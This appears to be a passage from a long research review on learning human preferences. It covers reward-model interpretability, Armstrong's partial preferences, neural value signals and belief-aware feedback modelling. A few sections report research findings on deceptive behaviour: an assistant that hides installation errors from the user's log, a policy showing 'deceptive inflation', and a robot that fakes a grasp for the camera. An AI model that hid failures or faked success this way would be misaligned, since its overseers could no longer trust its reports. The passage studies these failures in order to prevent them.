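Even the results can vary from one sample of people to another. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and learned a shared direction from each. The scores from the two directions correlated at 0.92, but the directions themselves had a similarity of only 0.37, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two models can therefore rank answers similarly and still look quite different to someone trying to interpret them.

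Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of a language model's internal activity with one trained on 500 million tokens, or pieces of text. For one common design, only 2% of the features closely matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data preserved the language model's behaviour almost as well.

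Earlier work found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Other work found that the unstable features carry little predictive information, so the most useful ones may be more reliable. These studies examined thousands of features in general language models. A set of 32 features learned from comparisons might be more stable, but testing this would require repeating the training.

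The direction found for a labeled concept can also vary with the examples used to define it. Eldagla and colleagues defined concepts such as confidence and repetition by having a language model write contrasting examples of each. When a different model wrote the examples, the new direction for repetition was weakly opposed to the old one, with a similarity of −0.25 on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite, although both sets of examples looked correct.

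### Is a component a value or a matter of style?

Many of the strongest components concern presentation. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 percentage points. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 percentage points.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, examined what a chatbot learns from such data. They kept a language model fixed and trained a small add-on to strengthen or weaken the model's sparse features until the model did well on a set of comparisons. They then sorted the features into style, such as formatting and punctuation, and alignment, such as honesty and safety. In one model, switching off the changes to style features raised the error score from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off the changes to alignment features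 raised it only to 2.63. In a larger model, the score rose from 2.46 to 3.21 for style and to 2.67 for alignment.

This suggests that training on comparisons can reward presentation much more than honesty. But the comparisons came from a version of UltraFeedback in which a reward model made the judgements, so the result may reflect that model's scoring more than people's preferences. The automatic sorting of features also agreed only moderately with manual sorting.

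A description can also make a component look like a value when it isn't one. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The drop seems to reflect this irrelevance rather than indifference to the environment, since three-quarters of the participants described themselves as politically central or left-leaning. A reward model that learned to penalise the topic could do so even when the environment is relevant to the question.

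The distinction between style and values isn't always clear either. Someone may choose bullet points because they look tidy, because they save time or because a screen reader handles them well. To find out why, a researcher could ask the person, or vary format and reading time independently.

### Do values have to be low-dimensional to be learnable?

If a few components explain most choices, learning what people want might be easier than it looks. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a blog post, makes a stronger claim, that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of channels. It supports this with a formula from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on learning from an expert's demonstrations. Their method is sure to work with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

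$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here k is the number of features, γ is the discount rate and ε is how far the system's total reward may fall below the expert's. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With γ at 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that complex values would be hopeless to learn.

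But the post's main text is wrong to call the formula's number of demonstrations necessary. The formula gives a number that is sufficient, as the post's footnote correctly says.

Abbeel and Ng's method estimates how much of each feature the expert collects on average, then looks for a policy that collects similar amounts. Their proof keeps the combined error over all k features small, which is why k appears at the front of the formula. But they also assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. A method that makes this largest error as small as possible needs only

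$$m \geq \frac{2}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

| Number of demonstrations that is enough | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's formula, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Abbeel and Ng's formula, γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Second formula, γ = 0.99 | 12 million | 21 million |

With the second formula, 1,000 features need less than twice as many demonstrations as 10. The post's tolerance of 0.1 is also much stricter than the 10% it describes. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward can reach 100, so 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum. Allowing a tenth of the maximum reduces Abbeel and Ng's own figure from 21 billion demonstrations to about 2 million.

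The evidence that preferences have few dimensions is mixed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* needed only 32 features per dataset to recover most of the predictable signal, and *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of it. But these numbers describe choices between particular sets of chatbot answers, and such choices can't reveal preferences about anything that doesn't vary between the answers. The post also cites Luo and colleagues' finding that the best heads mostly came early in the list. This is weak evidence about values, because the order of the heads depends on how answers differ and not on what people choose.

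A commenter on the post raises a deeper objection, that using few directions doesn't make a description short. A language model may represent "elephant" with a single direction, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works only because the rest of the model contains knowledge about elephants. Similarly, one shared direction was enough for the whole 3-point gain in Community Alignment, but that direction consists of 4,096 weights on numbers that an 8-billion-parameter model computes.

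Another commenter replies that the description can't be unlimited, because a model of that size stores its idea of goodness and everything else it has learned in about 8 gigabytes. That limits how long the description could be, but not how accurate the idea is.

The post proposes testing whether predictions of people's choices stop improving much after about 150 comparisons, as they should if values have about ten dimensions. Such a result would show that a system can quickly learn how much weight people give to features it already represents, but not how much it had to learn beforehand to represent them.

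## Can preferences be found in a person's mental models?

In 2019 Armstrong proposed looking for preferences in people's thinking, not only in their behaviour. In this proposal, the basic components are partial preferences, which are comparisons people make inside a mental model while holding everything else constant. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" expresses one, and so does "I don't want to go down that alley, because I might get mugged". An AI system would collect many of these and merge them into a single utility function. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that this approach would lead to safe AI and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

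### Defining a partial preference

Armstrong's original definition describes a possible world by the values of many variables. The foreground variables, Y, are the ones the person is thinking about, and the background variables, Z, are all the others. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, $y^+$ and $y^-$, such that

$$(y^+, z) \text{ is better than } (y^-, z) \text{ for every } z \text{ in } Z$$

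Suppose a woman is deciding whether to run or walk home. Her foreground variables might be how tired she will feel and whether she will be on time to meet a friend. The size of Sweden's economy and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe are in the background, and she prefers running whatever their values are, as long as they stay within a normal range. She would reconsider if Voyager 2 were about to land on her. Z therefore also contains her expectations about the world, most of which she has never put into words.

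This definition can't express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better". If $y^+$ is three people smiling and $y^-$ is two, the partial preference ranks three above two but doesn't rank one or four. Covering every number would take a separate partial preference for each pair, though the person has only one thought.

Armstrong then redefined a partial preference as a preorder, a ranking that may leave some pairs of worlds uncompared. If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must rank at least as high as C. Let w(n, v) be a world in which n people smile and v describes everything else. The thought about smiling becomes

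$$w(n, v) \leq w(m, v') \text{ exactly when } n \leq m \text{ and } v = v'$$

This ranks any number of smiles, but only between worlds that are otherwise the same. The worlds form separate chains, one for each v.

Armstrong turned each chain into numbers by spacing its worlds two points apart and centring them on zero, so worlds with zero, one, two and three smiles score −3, −1, 1 and 3. A reader pointed out a problem with comparing scores from different chains. Suppose a person thinks that more friendship is better when everyone has food and shelter, and that a country with a good safety net is better when she is very poor. Each thought produces a chain of two worlds, which score −1 and 1. Poverty with a safety net therefore scores 1 and comfort with little friendship scores −1, although she never compared the two and would probably choose comfort.

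Preorders also allow cycles. If someone thinks Australia's coastal cities get nicer the further clockwise you go, their ranking makes every city nicer than itself, and the only consistent scores rate all the cities equally.

A later version replaces the ranking with a one-to-one map, l, which takes a world and makes it worse in the one respect the person has in mind:

$$x \text{ is better than } l(x)$$

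For smiling, l(x) is the same world with one fewer person smiling. Applying l repeatedly produces a chain, and two worlds n steps apart in a chain of m worlds differ in score by n/(m − 1). In the chain from zero to three smiles, each smile adds a third of a point. Scores in different chains are not comparable, so comfort and poverty stay unranked until a later stage merges the partial preferences. The map also removes the need to vary foreground and background independently, which isn't always possible. For example, a village of 300 people can't contain a million smiles.

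The map sends each world to only one other, so a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches has to count as two partial preferences. It also doesn't show how much smiles matter compared with safety or money. Armstrong wants to give each partial preference a weight to show this, but concedes that the weight is hard to define. He thinks the best definition is an empirical matter that depends on how people model things in their heads.

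### Asking without creating the answer

People use very few of their preferences at any moment. Someone writing an email isn't thinking about politics, music or personal safety, although a question could bring any of these to mind. Armstrong therefore includes the comparisons a person would make in response to a one-step hypothetical, a brief prompt that leads them to imagine a situation and judge it. The prompt could be a friend's question or something on television, and the person has to think about it but doesn't have to answer.

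The prompt must be short and the first in its period, which might be a week. Strictly speaking, an observer can ask each person only one hypothetical question per period, because by the second question the person has already been thinking about the first. Nobody could collect the full set of answers this way, so the AI system would have to estimate how the person would have responded to a vast number of unasked questions.

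These restrictions exist because questions can create preferences. A person who has never considered whether Neanderthals should have human rights may form a view when asked, and a long conversation could lead them to a more extreme one. The danger is greater if the questioner has a stake in the result. For example, an AI system that scores well by satisfying the preferences it finds could steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong believes designers can remove this incentive, but short questions also leave less room for steering.

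A wish such as "if I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to believe it" could undo the restriction, because a long argument could then change almost anything. Armstrong would count such a wish only if a short prompt could meet its condition.

When a reader asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make something up, Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to depend on wording and timing, and to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions. But he also expects the pattern of contradictions to be informative. Unfamiliar cases, such as what people would owe to plants if plants were conscious, would get less weight.

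A short question can prompt a long series of thoughts. Armstrong imagines a supposed relic of the True Cross during the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could save it, but there is a 10% chance that all of them would die. One person might immediately answer that no object is worth a human life. This answer expresses a simple partial preference because it involves one model and one comparison.

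Another person might reason that the relic is probably fake but historically important, that millions of people would miss it, that firefighters accept such risks, and that the risk amounts to one expected death. They might conclude that the relic isn't worth the risk. Armstrong calls this answer composite. It contains several partial preferences, along with meta-preferences about which considerations should count. An AI system that recorded only the conclusion would miss these and treat the two people as having the same preference.

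### What an observer would have to know

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to a person or a machine. The example of Ana, who watches television every evening instead of joining her friends, shows how they differ.

| Level of access | What the observer has | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Everything Ana would do in every situation | The process that produces her behaviour |
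| White-box | The complete process, like a program whose variables have random names | Which parts are wants, beliefs or mistakes |
| Structured white-box | The process with correct labels on its parts | Nothing, as far as identifying wants is concerned |

Many different processes can produce the same behaviour, and favouring simple explanations helps an observer choose between them. It helps much less in deciding which parts of a process are beliefs and which are preferences. If two parts both feed into a third that selects actions, an observer could call the first "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the reverse, and both descriptions would be equally simple. To choose between these descriptions, the observer needs further assumptions, for example that beliefs change quickly with new information while preferences change slowly.

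Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* works through the labels for the poker player who may be calling Bob's bet in order to win his money or to flatter him by losing. Her program combines two estimates of her chance of winning:

$$P = a \times h_1 + (1 - a) \times h_2$$

Here $h_1$ depends on her cards, $h_2$ depends on Bob's manner, and $a$ sets how much she relies on the cards. One version of the program calls when $P$ is above 0.5, and another calls when $P$ is below 0.5. Suppose her cards suggest a 0.9 chance of winning, but Bob looks so confident that his manner suggests 0.2.

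| Rule for calling | Relies on | P | Action | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P above 0.5 | Cards | 0.9 | Call | Wants to win and expects to |
| P above 0.5 | Bob's manner | 0.2 | Fold | Wants to win but expects to lose |
| P below 0.5 | Cards | 0.9 | Fold | Wants to lose but expects to win |
| P below 0.5 | Bob's manner | 0.2 | Call | Wants to lose and expects to |

The program's code distinguishes the two calls, but the readings in the final column depend on P being her chance of winning. If $h_2$ were her estimate of Bob's chance of winning, the last row would describe someone who wants to win and expects to.

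Her program's other behaviour can support one label over another. We could reasonably treat $h_2$ as an estimate of her chances if it also depended on her own cards and she corrected it in the right direction whenever Bob showed his hand.

A part of a mental model can have a clear label even if it works badly. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "aquatic" for "dolphin", and Alice picks "New York". Suppose her idea of which words Bob associates with each other is wrong and gets worse every round. She might be trying to lose, but if this idea belongs to a larger model of Bob that becomes active whenever she sees or thinks about him, the better explanation is that she wants to win and misunderstands him.

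### When does a brain state stand for "rich"?

An observer trying to read "I wish I were rich" in someone's brain must know which activity stands for "rich". This is a case of the symbol grounding problem, which asks how a symbol inside a mind or machine comes to refer to something outside it. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong proposes that an internal variable X stands for a feature of the world x, in a given set of environments, if an observer who knows X can predict x well in those environments.

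One measure of this is the conditional entropy H(x | X), the uncertainty about x that remains once X is known. Suppose half the people a man meets are rich. Before looking at his brain, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether each person is rich. If a brain state distinguishes rich from poor correctly 90% of the time, and is equally accurate for both, about 0.47 bits remain. If it is right only half the time, the whole bit remains, and the state doesn't stand for "rich".

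The set of environments matters because a symbol can work in some environments and fail in others. *Syntax vs semantics* compares ways to detect an intruder in a greenhouse. An alarm on the door usually goes off when someone enters, but a burglar can climb through a window and the wind can blow the door open. The alarm's signal tracks the door's electrical circuit better than it tracks intruders. A human guard is much harder to fool, so the guard's belief that someone is inside is a better symbol for an intruder, although a clever enough disguise could still fool the guard.

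Similarly, if every rich person the man knows drives an expensive car, one brain state could equally well represent wealth or expensive cars. An observer could find out which by seeing how he reacts to a millionaire on a bicycle. Armstrong argues that the ambiguity does little harm in normal experience, where the two go together. It matters more when an AI system can change the world in unusual ways, such as giving the man a fleet of expensive cars but no money.

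Some concepts no longer have a clear meaning outside familiar settings. People who want "natural" food, for example, often assume that it is healthy, traditional and free of pollution. Armstrong suggests that an AI system could follow these associations in those settings.

Correlation alone can't identify the right variables. An observer could match any brain state to a nearby waterfall by listing everything the water did while the state was active and calling that list the state's meaning. Armstrong would therefore penalise complicated definitions. The observer could also choose the wrong internal variable. A very capable AI system could use everything a man sees and hears to estimate someone's wealth better than he can, but the estimate would be the system's, not his. Armstrong suggests looking instead for the activity that occurs when the man is asked whether someone is rich and forms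 his answer.

A commenter on *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* objects that it assumes the mind contains neat variables. People learn what a cup is by using cups, long before they know the word, and this knowledge may not take the form of a symbol. A wish to be rich is also hard to identify, because the person isn't rich and the wish matches nothing in the world. An observer might first find the mental state that represents "rich" when the person sees wealth, and then look for the same state when he imagines being rich, but would still have to recognise that he was wishing and not worrying.

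### How this avoids the impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what an observer can infer from a policy, and a policy doesn't include the thinking behind it. Two people could behave identically in every situation while making different comparisons in their heads, and they would then have different preferences under Armstrong's definition.

The theorem still holds. Armstrong supplies the normative assumption it requires by choosing to count comparisons in mental models as preferences. He acknowledges that nothing about the universe forces this choice. Someone else could count only what people choose, or what they would endorse after years of reflection, and could infer different preferences from the same brain.

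Armstrong's definition of partial preferences, which relies on mental models, conflicts with some forms of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. On the strictest version, two systems that always respond to the same inputs in the same way have the same mental states. If a machine used a table to look up Ana's response to every possible situation, it would behave exactly as she does, but it would contain no mental models and so no partial preferences. A strict functionalist would therefore have to reject Armstrong's definition, while one who also cares about a system's internal organisation could accept it.

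*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, an earlier sketch of the proposal, lists two indirect ways to learn about mental models without this conflict. One is to look for regret and surprise, which show that events didn't match what a person expected. The other is to use what people say when they have little reason to lie, as when a relaxed person confides in a computer instead of speaking in front of the whole office. Both methods use only behaviour, but researchers must first decide which behaviour counts as regret and which situations make people honest, and they would probably rely on their own mental models to do so.

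### Could the labels exist only in the observer's mind?

A reader of Armstrong's account of the three levels asked what would happen if no part of the brain corresponded to "preference". The reader suggested that preferences might be something onlookers calculate from many parts of the brain, like a country's average income, which no single citizen has. Armstrong replied that the onlookers' calculation is itself a labelled model. He agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting people, and thought they might turn out to be a natural one once somebody had defined them carefully.

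Another reader argued that any intelligent observer would find the idea of preferences useful. For example, knowing that each hockey team wants to score in the other's goal makes it much easier to explain why the teams change direction after the break. Armstrong answered that the simplest way to divide up a process isn't necessarily the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that only research could show how closely the two match.

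*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* argues that values appear only in descriptions of people that are more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Training an AI system purely to predict people would push it towards lower-level descriptions, which contain no values. The post suggests that extracting even one partial preference, together with the mental model behind it, may require a general ability to interpret people as they interpret each other. It also argues that large models with plenty of computing power might do better than a system built from parts that humans designed.

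*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) gives a concrete example of this worry. Suppose a man feels fear and disgust together only when he is cold. An observer could treat the combination as a single feature called "cold" and use it to predict the temperature correctly, even though the man has no such concept and the label exists only in the observer's model.

Armstrong replies that people talk to one another as well as observe one another, and they use shared words to form their own concepts, so a warning about a tiger means much the same to everyone who hears it. Language also lets people discover differences that everyday life would never expose. This is a good reason to trust labels for common concepts in common situations, but a weaker reason to trust them for feelings that people rarely discuss, or for an AI system whose concepts didn't develop through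 ordinary conversation.

A more radical objection is that a person has no "actual preferences" to check the labels against, only the preferences contained in whichever model of the person the designer chooses. Armstrong accepts much of this, and describes the aim as constructing a person's utility function instead of discovering it.

### What brain recordings can show

Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole. In the closest research, neuroscientists look for signals related to value while people or animals choose between simple rewards.

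*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) reports recordings from 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys, a region behind the eyes that is important for decisions. The monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting them, with a separate coloured bar showing each attribute. At any moment during the choice, 20–30% of the neurons tracked only one attribute of one drink. About 10% tracked both attributes of the chosen drink together, as neurons representing its overall value would.

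When a monkey looked at one drink's sweetness, the neural signal also depended, in the opposite direction, on the sweetness of the other drink. Perkins and Rich interpret this as a comparison of the same attribute across drinks. The monkeys' mistakes fit that interpretation. They chose less accurately when one drink's sweetness bar grew as sweetness rose and the other's shrank, but not when the mismatch was between sweetness and probability within the same drink.

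A comparison along one attribute at a time looks rather like a partial preference. But the experiment displayed the attributes separately, which may have encouraged the monkeys to compare them this way. Judging the height of a bar is also much simpler than imagining life as a rich person.

Other evidence suggests that the same region represents overall value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reviews experiments in which neurons responded less to a smell once the animal had drunk its fill of the matching juice, so their activity depended on how much the animal wanted the juice and not just on the smell. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, overlapping regions of the human brain respond to the value of money, food and attractive faces, and one area tracks the rate at which people trade money for faces. Such a signal could help estimate the weights of partial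 preferences, but it wouldn't show which mental model a person was using.

Researchers can also predict choices from neural recordings. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) trained a network on 23 sessions of recordings from two monkeys, with about 28 neurons per session. The network correctly predicted which of two juice rewards a monkey would choose more than 70% of the time on average. It also did better than chance when the rewards were equal, so the size of the rewards can't fully explain its predictions.

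*Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (Gill, Omidbeigi et al., 2025) reports similar recordings from nine people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients chose between $10 later and a smaller amount immediately. Pooled across patients, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex just before the decision predicted their choices with 78% accuracy, and activity in two other regions did so with about 73%. But a patient might take the smaller sum because she is impatient, needs it today or doubts that the $10 will arrive. She would be comparing different things in each case, and predicting her choice doesn't show which.

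Some systems already learn from brain signals. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used scalp recordings from 12 people to detect when they noticed an error. Adding this signal to the reward sped up an AI agent's learning for nearly all 12. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) does something similar with light-based measurements of blood flow in the brain. Both methods detect that a person disapproves of something, but not what they compared it with. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes the more ambitious goal of inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural activity together, which it describes as an unsolved challenge.

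### What people's own words can show

Asking people to think aloud is cheaper than recording their neurons and comes closer to Armstrong's idea. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026), 72 people explained their reasoning before each of 19 choices between gambles. A language model then used either their choices alone or both their choices and explanations to propose models of how each person decided.

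The researchers tested these models on ten choices that the language model hadn't seen. With the explanations, the best model fitted better for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%) and no better for the other 29, and the average improvement was statistically significant. The explanations also systematically changed which kinds of mechanism the language model proposed. These results support Armstrong's claim that choices leave out information about how people think. However, a better fit doesn't prove that a model's parts match the parts of a person's thinking.

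*HugAgent* (2025) builds a map of each person's beliefs from an interview. The program picks out concepts from open-ended answers and, once it has at least three, asks follow-up questions about how they affect each other. It then links the concepts with arrows, each labelled with a confidence score and whether one thing increases or decreases the other. For instance, a person might believe that new flats lower rents but increase traffic. Such a map could supply the setting for a partial preference, but it doesn't record which outcome the person would prefer. The follow-up questions also go well beyond a one-step hypothetical, so the interview might create some of the beliefs it records.

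Turning words into a model is difficult even for people. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews attempts to elicit beliefs about causes through numbers, words and diagrams. Using numbers requires too many questions once a model has more than a few parts, and using diagrams means assuming that people's beliefs fit a particular format. Words are closest to how people naturally talk about causes, but they are hard to interpret consistently. When one coder read a statement as containing an indirect effect, such as new flats drawing in residents who then add to the traffic, a second coder drew the same diagram only 21% of the time. An AI system trained to extract mental models from speech would therefore have few agreed answers to learn from.

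## How can feedback be corrected for what the person believed?

People can know exactly what they want and still give misleading feedback, because they judge what they think happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot to grasp objects by asking people which of two clips came closer to the goal. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The raters preferred a grasp and picked what looked like one, but they were wrong to believe that the robot had grasped the object.

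The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. That works when somebody has noticed the problem and can provide a better view. Otherwise, a system could try to work out what the raters thought they saw.

### Real features and believed features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe what a person cares about as a list of features. For a course of events ξ, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature ω is really present. The person sees an observation o, such as a video clip, and $\varepsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly they believe the feature is present. $R(\omega)$ is the reward they attach to it. The true return, or total value of the events to that person, is

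$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega)$$

and the return they report is

$$G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

Both formulas contain the same rewards. Given the person's beliefs, a learner can therefore work out the rewards from the reported return and use them to calculate the true return. The beliefs can be wrong even if nothing is hidden, as when someone reads a whole proof and misses a mistake in it.

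Suppose the robot's task has two features, "ball grasped" and "hand in front of ball". A rater assigns a reward of 1 to a grasped ball and 0 to a hand in front of the ball. She rates two clips, and the robot doesn't grasp the ball in either.

| Clip | What happened | What she believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap hidden from the camera | Hand in front of ball | Ball grasped | 1 |
| Gap visible | Hand in front of ball | Hand in front of ball | 0 |

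A naive learner assumes that she saw what happened. From the first clip alone, it infers a reward of 1 for a hand in front of the ball. Adding the second clip lowers its estimate to 0.5, which still rewards the wrong behaviour. Neither clip gives it any information about grasping. If it also had a feature for whether the gap was hidden, it could fit both ratings perfectly by rewarding the robot for hiding the gap.

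A learner given her beliefs infers from the first clip that grasping is worth 1, and from the second that a hand in front of the ball is worth 0. It correctly assigns both clips a true return of 0, and it learns to reward grasping even though neither clip shows a grasp.

### When do the ratings contain enough information?

Now suppose the picture is so flat that the rater always believes both features are present, and equally strongly. Her ratings then depend only on the sum of the two rewards. If the sum is 1, grasping could be worth 1 and a hand in front 0, but the values could also be 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. More ratings of this kind won't show which pair is right. The ambiguity matters because the hand can really be in front of the ball without grasping it, and the three pairs then give returns of 0, 1 and −2.

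Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if all the rewards that fit the person's feedback give the same true return for every possible course of events. Their Theorem 2.11 gives a sufficient condition, which is that every set of true feature strengths is a weighted sum of sets of believed ones:

$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o}\,\varepsilon(o)$$

The weights Z, which can be negative, also convert the rater's ratings into the true return, so $G(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o}\,G_O(o)$. In the table, the rater believes once in only a grasp and once in only a hand in front, so weights can combine these two beliefs to match any real event. If she always believed in both equally, no weights could produce a hand in front without a grasp.

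A person can therefore make many mistakes and still give useful feedback. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates computer code and misses a security flaw in a block that otherwise works. If she never notices a flaw in any block, a reward function that favours flaws fits her ratings as well as one that penalises them. But suppose she rates that block 1 and a similar block −9 because she spots the flaw in the second. A learner can infer from the difference that a flaw is worth −10 to her and correct the first rating from 1 to −9, but only if it knows about the flaw she missed.

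Knowing something about the person's rewards in advance can also make up for missing feedback. In another example, a child's taste in stories depends on rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Ratings of four suitable stories are enough to find her reward for each. If the only scary story is missing, the other three are enough as long as the learner is told in advance that her reward for scariness is exactly the opposite of her reward for moral lessons.

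If the condition only barely holds, small errors may matter a great deal. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an earlier version of the theory, in which a person assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states. It proves that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results for discount rates, where even a tiny error could be disastrous. However, the bound on the error in the inferred return grows as the beliefs get closer to being ambiguous, for example if the rater almost always believes both robot features are present together.

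*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a related bound for algorithms that have to estimate a hidden state. Errors in the algorithm's model of the world cause errors in its beliefs, which cause errors in the learned rewards. However, this result concerns beliefs that an algorithm computes rather than a person's mistaken beliefs.

### What happens if a system ignores beliefs?

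Lang, Foote and colleagues also proved that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback favours whatever looks best to the person. They assume that the same events always look the same. If the policy that looks best is not actually the best one, it must have at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better than the best one partly because it makes the person overestimate its results more. The second is overjustification, where the policy sacrifices real value to stop the person underestimating its results.

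In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the user sees. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation. A trusting user will assume it was skipped, so the assistant gets better feedback by hiding errors. In another version, successful installations leave no message. A suspicious user assumes nothing was installed, so the assistant learns to fill the log with details the user doesn't want to read.

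One study tested four settings with an artificial user whose beliefs were known. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while a method that took the user's beliefs into account found it in three of the four. In the remaining setting, the assistant trained with this method still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback revealed only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes. One of the three successes was lucky, because the theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous there too. In a separate example, some rewards that fit the feedback under the correct beliefs lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the beliefs.

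### Can a system infer beliefs from behaviour?

The artificial user's beliefs were known, but a real person's have to be estimated. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents an early method for inferring false beliefs about how the world works. For example, a driver may skid on an icy road because she expects the tyres to grip. Her steering would have been nearly right if they had.

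Reddy and colleagues start with tasks where the person's goal is known and look for beliefs that would make the person's actions sensible. They then use those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown. A single task isn't enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything the person did. The researchers therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that the person's beliefs are fairly close to reality.

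In a simulated grid world, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from a user with false beliefs, but learned accurate ones when given the beliefs the method had inferred. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked much worse. Reddy and colleagues connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, since a person's false beliefs affect how their rewards lead to behaviour.

They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft using thrusters. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then replaced each command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose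 from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone may know how fast the game runs but be unable to react in time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may similarly know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because planning is hard. The method also used at most seven numbers to describe these beliefs in games of this kind, and describing someone's beliefs about a long piece of code would take far more.

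### Covering a person's features

A belief model also needs a list of features, but nobody has a full list of what a person cares about. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with what they call covering. An engineer's model covers a person's real one if, for any rewards the person might attach to their own features, some rewards on the engineer's features give the same true returns and the same reported returns. They prove that if the covering model is also complete, any rewards in it that fit the feedback give the correct true return.

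Suppose the rater thinks about how firmly the robot is holding the ball, while the engineer's model has separate features for contact with the left finger and contact with the right. The engineer's model covers the rater's if firmness is the average of the two contacts, both in reality and in the rater's beliefs as the engineer's model describes them.

A covering model can have more ambiguity than the one it covers. If the rater always believes that both fingers are touching the ball or that neither is, her ratings don't show how much each finger counts, so the engineer can't score a clip in which only one finger touches it. Requiring both fingers to have the same reward would solve the problem. Lang and Forré use a similar restriction in an example where a person watches a robot hand press a button but can't distinguish some scenes from their mirror images. They remove the ambiguity by assuming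 that the person values mirror images equally.

To build a covering model in practice, they propose using foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, like those behind chatbots. The procedure would have three steps:

1. A network reads what the person saw, and its internal activity stands for the features the person believes are present.
2. Training finds weights on that activity that reproduce the person's ratings.
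3. A capable network reads the full record of events, and engineers apply the same weights to its internal activity to estimate the true return.

The network in the first step has to miss whatever the person would miss. This is easiest when the information isn't in the clip, because the network doesn't receive it either, and harder when the person overlooks something the clip shows. For the harder case, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, training it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal.

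One reason for doubt is that a network can imitate a person's answers while its internal activity still registers the flaw. Lang and Forré cite work in which researchers could sometimes tell from a network's internal activity that a statement was true even though the network's output was false. Against this doubt, they cite a network trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose internal activity also helped to predict their brain activity.

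The results have quite different standing.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If believed feature strengths can be combined to match every true one, feedback determines the true return | Theorem |
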